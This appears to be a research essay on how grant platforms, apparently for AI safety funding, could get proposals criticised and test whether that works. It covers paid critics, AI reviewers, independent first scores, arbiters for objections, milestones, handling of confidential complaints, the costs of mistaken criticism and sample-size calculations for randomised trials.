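Criticism can also come from people who have no vote. The Alexander von Humboldt Foundation, which funds research visits to and from Germany, used to ask specialists for full reviews. Sixty percent of its invitations failed, and 100 of 235 applications got one review instead of the required two. In 2022 it tried groups of about seven researchers, who discussed about eleven applications anonymously online over a few months. One or two people closest to the topic wrote a full review, and the others commented only on the parts they understood, so a statistician could check just the analysis.

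Van den Besselaar and Mom compared four fields that used these groups with four similar ones that didn't. The groups appeared to save time and brought in many more reviewers. Most of the reviewers thought the reviews were at least as good as conventional ones, but they were judging their own work, and again nobody counted errors. The groups gave no scores or rankings. They passed their written criticisms to a specialist who advised the foundation's selection committee, so the committee received the objections without a score it could use instead of reading them.

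## How a grant platform could keep questions open and test the results

The table gives a rough probability for each of the five steps from a flaw in a proposal to a changed grant, given that the earlier steps have happened. The first three estimates draw on studies of journals and conferences. The last two are guesses, because nobody has measured those steps for grants.

| Step | Chance | Basis | Flaws that change a grant if this chance rises by 0.2 | If this step never fails |
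|---|---|---|---|---|
| A qualified person reads the proposal | 0.5 | Between a fifth and just over half of papers drew comments in open journal trials | 5.0% | 7.2% |
| They find the flaw | 0.4 | Planted-error studies suggest 0.2 to 0.33, raised here for specialists | 5.4% | 9.0% |
| They point it out | 0.6 | 68% of surveyed researchers would comment if they could stay anonymous | 4.8% | 6.0% |
| The question stays open after the reply | 0.6 | Guess | 4.8% | 6.0% |
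| The funder acts on it | 0.5 | Guess | 5.0% | 7.2% |

Multiplying the five chances gives 0.036, so about 4 percent of flaws would lead to a changed grant. Better detection helps most because it is the least likely step, and the same increase is proportionally larger for a smaller chance. But even if readers caught every flaw, the total would reach only 9 percent, so a platform needs rules that improve several steps together.

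### Two paid critics for each proposal

Paying critics to review a proposal makes them more likely to read it, find its flaws and report them. Nearly everyone who accepts the job will read the proposal and report what they find, so the chances of reading and reporting might both rise to 0.95. If half of the flaws are easy to find, and each critic finds 70 percent of the easy ones and 10 percent of the hard ones, adding a second critic raises detection from 40 to 55 percent. With these numbers, 15 percent of flaws would change a grant, about four times as many as before.

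The closest thing to a pilot was in psychology. Lakens and Tiokhin (2020), in *The Red Team Challenge (Part 3)*, describe how they and two colleagues paid five critics $200 each to find errors in a manuscript ready to submit. The organisers chose the critics at random from 22 volunteers, one for each of five kinds of expertise. In three weeks the critics filed 107 reports. A neutral arbiter found 18 distinct critical issues in the reports, five of them major, including two previously unknown limitations of the experiment's main manipulation. The manuscript's authors held it back and began a new study.

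The exercise cost $1,660, or about $330 per major error, including $660 donated to charity for the errors found. That looks cheap, but it covered only one manuscript, whose authors had volunteered it for criticism, and Lakens and Tiokhin conclude only that such an exercise is feasible. They also thought the study would have been much better if the critics had been involved before the authors ran it, which is when a grant platform would use them.

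There is good evidence that a second critic adds new points. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Pairs of human reviewers overlapped on only 3 percent of their points. By another measure in the study, a second reviewer also made about a quarter of the first one's points, but most of what each wrote was still new.

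Paying two critics $250 each would cost 3.3 percent of a $15,000 grant or 0.25 percent of a $200,000 grant. Staff would also need time to recruit them. If people responded as they did at the medical journal that paid this much, the platform would have to invite about four people to get two reviews.

Finding suitable reviewers may be a bigger obstacle than paying them. ERROR, the Swiss programme that pays people to check published papers, has struggled to find reviewers with the technical skill and no conflict of interest, according to Nature. AI safety is a smaller field than psychology, so finding them could be even harder. A platform could pair one specialist, whose conflicts it discloses to the funder, with a statistician or experimentalist from another field.

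AI systems could serve as extra critics at little cost. In the study by Kim and colleagues, 60 percent of the criticisms from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 were correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48 percent for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. About a quarter of the AI systems' points were ones no human had raised. But the AI reviewers sometimes misjudged a subfield's conventions or inflated minor issues. The overlap among their criticisms was also 21 percent, much higher than among the humans'.

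*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) seems to suggest the opposite. It reports that different models caught surprisingly different errors among 100 planted in ten psychology papers. Both results can be right, since two models can share a fifth of their complaints and still catch different errors. The psychology study didn't count false alarms, so it can't show how much extra checking a second model would create.

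Proposals may be harder for AI to assess than papers. *SoundnessBench* (2026) took 100 sound research proposals and replaced their datasets and measures with ones from an unrelated field. GPT-5.4 approved 77 percent of the originals but only 1 percent of the altered versions. However, it was too lenient with the subtler flaws that occur naturally in weak proposals. Newer models are stronger, but a funder should test them on subtle flaws before relying on them.

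*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) argues that criticism is becoming easy to produce, but that it is still hard to work out which criticisms are true and important. The human critics should therefore see the AI's list of criticisms before the applicants do, and pass on only those they would be willing to make under their own names.

### First scores before anyone sees the comments

Reviewers should record a score and a sentence of explanation before they can read anyone else's. In the Harvard experiment with fabricated scores, reviewers who changed their minds almost always moved towards the false numbers. Boudreau counts two exceptions in 761 cases.

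Boudreau also casts doubt on the finding that low scores change reviewers' ratings more than high ones do, because some reviewers had little room to move up or down the scale. Among those who started near the middle, false low scores lowered ratings by 0.62 points and false high scores raised them by 0.56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The case for independent first scores therefore rests much more on reviewers' general tendency to conform than on a special bias against risky projects.

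repliCATS, a University of Melbourne project in which groups judge the credibility of research, already works this way. Reviewers submit a first estimate, then see the group's anonymised estimates, discuss the paper and submit a revised one. grantmaking.ai, which let its reviewers see each other's scores, could copy this for the price of a form and a few days' delay.

A first score is less informed than a later one, and a reviewer who has committed to an 8 may be reluctant to drop to a 3 when someone spots a fatal flaw. The funder should therefore base its decisions on the revised scores and keep the first ones to measure what the discussion changed.

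### A list of objections that applicants can't close themselves

In a long comment thread, applicants can answer the easy objections and skip the hard ones. To prevent this, a platform could list each serious objection separately, with the evidence that would settle it. The entry for the imaginary lie detector might read, "The probe may be detecting the instruction to lie. A test on unprompted bluffs would settle this."

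The list of serious objections has to be short. Human reviews in the study by Kim and colleagues contained nine separate criticisms on average, and one contained 72. A limit of three serious objections per critic would force critics to choose, and they could post everything else in an ordinary thread. The limit could exclude a fourth objection that turns out to matter, but three serious objections would presumably be enough to show that a proposal has major problems.

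Someone other than the applicants should then decide when an objection is closed. The psychology project had an arbiter for this. According to *Get your research project reviewed by the red team* (2020), the organisers promised that he would decide openly and that they would publish the authors' responses. The Unjournal's *Evaluator Responses & Discussion* similarly puts evaluators' main critiques of research papers and the authors' responses in one place.

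The arbiter shouldn't be the critic or the grantmaker, since the *BMJ*'s critics and editors judged the same replies so differently. The arbiter could mark each objection as answered, unresolved or accepted as a risk. A funder may sensibly back a project with a known weakness, and the "accepted as a risk" label would let it do so while acknowledging the weakness.

If 300 proposals each drew six serious objections and each objection took 20 minutes to judge, the arbiter would need 600 hours, or about four months of full-time work. A bigger worry is that marking an objection "answered" could discourage further questions even more than an applicant's reassurance does. The arbiter should have to name the evidence that settled the objection, and the critic should be able to reopen it once by explaining what is still missing. If this raised the chance that a valid question stays open from 60 to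 80 percent, the share of flaws that change a grant would rise from 15 to 20 percent.

### Milestones and a record of changes

The funder can withhold part of a grant until an unresolved objection has been tested. Suppose the bargaining game test would cost $20,000 of the lie detector project's $200,000 grant, and the probe has a 40 percent chance of failing. A funder that pays for this test first, and releases the other $180,000 only if the probe passes, saves $72,000 on average compared with paying the full grant upfront.

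Habryka opposed conditions on grants, arguing that they lead grantees to do the minimum and hide the rest. That risk is greatest when a grantee gets paid only for a good result. The funder can reduce it by paying for the test in full whatever the result, requiring the team to publish the data, and deciding on the rest of the grant afterwards. Even then, the team can't promise anyone a year's salary until the test is over. Exploratory work may not have a test worth waiting for.

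Milestones might make funders more willing to act on an objection, since they would no longer have to choose between ignoring it and rejecting the project. If the chance that they act rose from 0.5 to 0.7, all the rules together would bring the share of flaws stopped to 28 percent, so most would still get through. No study supports the assumed rise to 0.7.

Finally, the platform should publish what changed. It could keep the original plan next to the final one and note which objection, if any, led to each change. This would take a few minutes per grant and provide evidence of how objections change plans, which no AI safety platform seems to have now. Some applicants would dislike a permanent record of their mistakes, so the platform could let rejected applicants take their plans down.

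### Dangerous and personal matters

Information hazards and some personal allegations don't belong on a public page. For example, Young had heard of at least one regrantor who gave money to people they found attractive. A platform shouldn't publish hearsay like this about a named person, but a donor would want someone to check it.

Lightcone Commons lets evaluators restrict a sensitive evaluation to particular funders and other evaluators. A public platform could send sensitive matters to a staff member who has no part in the funding decision. For a dangerous project, it could give the two paid critics the withheld details under a confidentiality agreement.

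An applicant could lose a grant because of an accusation they never hear. Before the funder sees a complaint, the staff member should tell the applicant its substance and invite an answer, unless doing so would expose the person who complained or spread dangerous information. These exceptions will sometimes be unfair to the applicant. The platform should not note beside a project's name that it has received a confidential complaint, because readers would assume the worst. It could publish the total number of complaints in each round and their outcomes.

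### What wrong criticisms cost

Critics will also make serious objections that are wrong. Suppose they raise such objections to 20 percent of sound proposals, applicants fail to clear up 30 percent of them, and the funder acts on half of those. Then 3 percent of sound proposals would be harmed. For every 100 applications, the table compares this harm with the benefit of paid critics, who would improve or stop 15 percent of flawed proposals.

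| Applications with a serious flaw | Flawed grants changed | Sound projects harmed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 30 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| 60 | 8.9 | 1.2 |

These error rates are invented, but with any such rates, the balance between help and harm depends heavily on how many proposals are flawed to begin with. Nobody knows that share for AI safety. According to the University of Aberdeen's *Improving pre-funding peer review to increase the informativeness of randomized trials (INFORM)*, some estimates of the share of clinical trials that go ahead with serious flaws start at around 60 percent. A funder that has already rejected most weak applications could be much closer to the top row, where criticism harms more projects than it helps.

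In the middle row, where grants are $50,000, stopping the 4.5 flawed grants saves about $220,000. If a sound project is worth three times what it costs, rejecting 2.1 sound projects loses $210,000 in net value. The critics cost another $50,000, so the funder would end up slightly worse off.

The funder does much better by responding to a disputed objection with a $5,000 test instead of a rejection. If the tests give the right answer, the sound projects go ahead after a delay, and the funder comes out about $140,000 ahead. Milestones are therefore more valuable than you would estimate from the chain of probabilities alone.

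### A trial with three groups

A funder could test whether these measures work by randomly assigning applications to three groups. The first would get the funder's ordinary review. The second would get ordinary review plus reports from two paid critics, which only the funder and the applicants would see. The third would get ordinary review plus open public comment. All applicants would have to agree to publication in advance, since otherwise the public group would contain more of the confident ones. All three groups would have the same deadline and chance to revise.

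A panel of specialists would then read every original application, without knowing its group, and list any serious flaws. The panel has to work from the originals because counting only the flaws that critics reported would make the groups with more critics seem to have worse proposals. The panel would then read the final plan and the funder's decision, with all comments removed, and judge whether the applicants had fixed each flaw or the funder had refused the money. It would also count the sound proposals that each group lost.

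Suppose ordinary review deals with 20 percent of flawed proposals. If paid critics catch 15 percent of the other 80 percent, as estimated above, the total rises to 32 percent. The number of flawed proposals needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.20 and p₂ is 0.32. The 1.96 sets a 5 percent risk of mistaking chance for an effect, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. The answer is about 206 per group, or 618 in all. Comparing both new groups with ordinary review gives chance two opportunities to mislead, and a stricter threshold to allow for this would raise the number to about 250 per group.

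If 30 percent of applications have a serious flaw, the trial needs about 2,060 applications. At 10 percent it needs 6,180.

Public comment would be much harder to test. Based on the chain, it would catch about 4 percent of the flaws that ordinary review misses, raising the share of flaws caught from 20 percent to only 23 percent. Detecting that increase would take about 3,200 flawed proposals per group. Both predictions may also be too optimistic, because the flaws that staff miss are probably the ones that are hard to find.

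The paid critics differ from the public in pay, expertise and privacy, so the trial couldn't show which of these caused a difference in results. A fourth group, whose paid critics publish their reports, would isolate the effect of publicity but would need another 206 flawed proposals. If the funder has a fixed sum, rejecting a proposal in one group frees money for the others, so each group should have its own budget. A grantmaker who learns about a flaw from a critic may also start noticing it in other groups' proposals, which would make the groups look more alike.

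### What one round could show

A single round of 300 applications would contain perhaps 90 flawed ones, or 30 per group. With groups that small, the test could reliably detect only a very large improvement, from 20 percent to about 53 percent. Finding no significant difference therefore wouldn't show that criticism had failed.

One round could still replace some of the guesses in the chain with measurements. With 100 proposals open to public comment, the organisers could estimate, to within about ten percentage points, what share received a comment from a qualified person. They could also record how many critics accept, how often applicants change their plans and how many objections turn out to be wrong. These figures would show which step fails most often, which would help the organisers choose the next rule to try.

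A trial of criticism could reach larger numbers by combining rounds that follow the same design. The British Academy has randomised over 2,000 applications since 2023, in rounds of around 500, according to RoRI's *AFIRE Funders' Forum Event series (2024-2025)*. It was testing a lottery among good applications for £10,000 grants. Lightcone Commons plans a round every three months, so seven rounds of 300 would supply the 2,060 applications in under two years.

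Flaw detection is easier to study than funding decisions, because every review method can assess the same proposals, as when the Volkswagen Foundation ran two kinds of review side by side. Researchers can also plant flaws. *Tampered ML* (2026) inserted realistic flaws into experiment designs from published machine-learning papers. Human reviewers compared each altered design with the original, chose the sounder one, and then judged whether the planted flaw was real and serious. *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (2026) used a similar method on real proposals to a British research council to test AI reviewers.

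A platform could add flaws to a few past proposals, with the original applicants' permission, and mix them in with the proposals each critic reviews. It would tell critics that some are tests. This would show how many of the added flaws critics find, but not whether a funder would take their criticism into account.

### Trials under way

The most similar project is INFORM, funded by the Gates Foundation, which aims to catch design flaws in medical trials before a funder pays for them. Trial Forge's *INFORM project summary* (2026) says the team will work with at least one funder to change its review process, try the new process in a real funding call and develop ways to measure whether it is better. The team has already published a set of design questions that other funders may adapt, Trial Forge's *The INFORM Structured Grant Form for Trials* (2026).

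A form may not be enough. Boudreau describes experiments with hundreds of journal submissions in which prompts reminding reviewers to check basic details brought no meaningful improvement. But the questions on INFORM's form are answered by applicants, who can still change the design.

RoRI, the Research on Research Institute, helps several funders run experiments at once. In one of these, described in slides by Stafford (2026), agency staff predict which proposals are least likely to succeed, but their predictions don't affect any decision. Participating schemes are due to finish by the end of 2026. A cautious AI safety funder could adapt this design by commissioning reports from critics, keeping them sealed until it has made its decisions, and then checking what it missed.

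Other researchers are studying who should review grant proposals. *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance* (2025), a trial registered by a researcher in Milan, was due to run until February 2026. None of these projects randomly assigns proposals to receive public comment.

### An experiment on replies

Testing whether a reassurance ends a question too early would cost much less money. Researchers could take several realistic proposals, each with a planted flaw, and add a comment to each that correctly identifies the flaw. In one version, the comment would have no reply. In another, the applicants would reply with a bare reassurance. In a third, they would report a specific test and link to the data. Readers with some technical training would each see one randomly chosen version of each proposal, then write comments and a funding recommendation.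 The researchers would tell them the study's real purpose afterwards.

The main outcome would be whether a reader pursues the objection by repeating it, asking for evidence or recommending a condition. If 40 percent do so when there is no reply and 25 percent do so after a bare reassurance, the experiment would need about 150 readings of each version to detect the difference, or 450 across the three versions. If each person read four proposals, 113 people could provide that many readings, but 150 would be safer because one person's four answers won't be independent.

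If the reassurance and the silence produced the same result, empty replies would be only a nuisance. A drop after the checkable answer would be welcome, provided the data settled the matter. The researchers should include a few mistaken objections to identify readers who give up on every objection or none.

A fourth version could add the label "answered" to the bare reassurance. If readers then pursued the objection even less, the arbiter's label would be making premature closure worse, and the platform should publish the arbiter's reasons without a label.

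A live platform could run the same test by hiding existing replies from a random half of later readers until they had written their own comments. It would hide replies because it couldn't ask real applicants to write empty ones.
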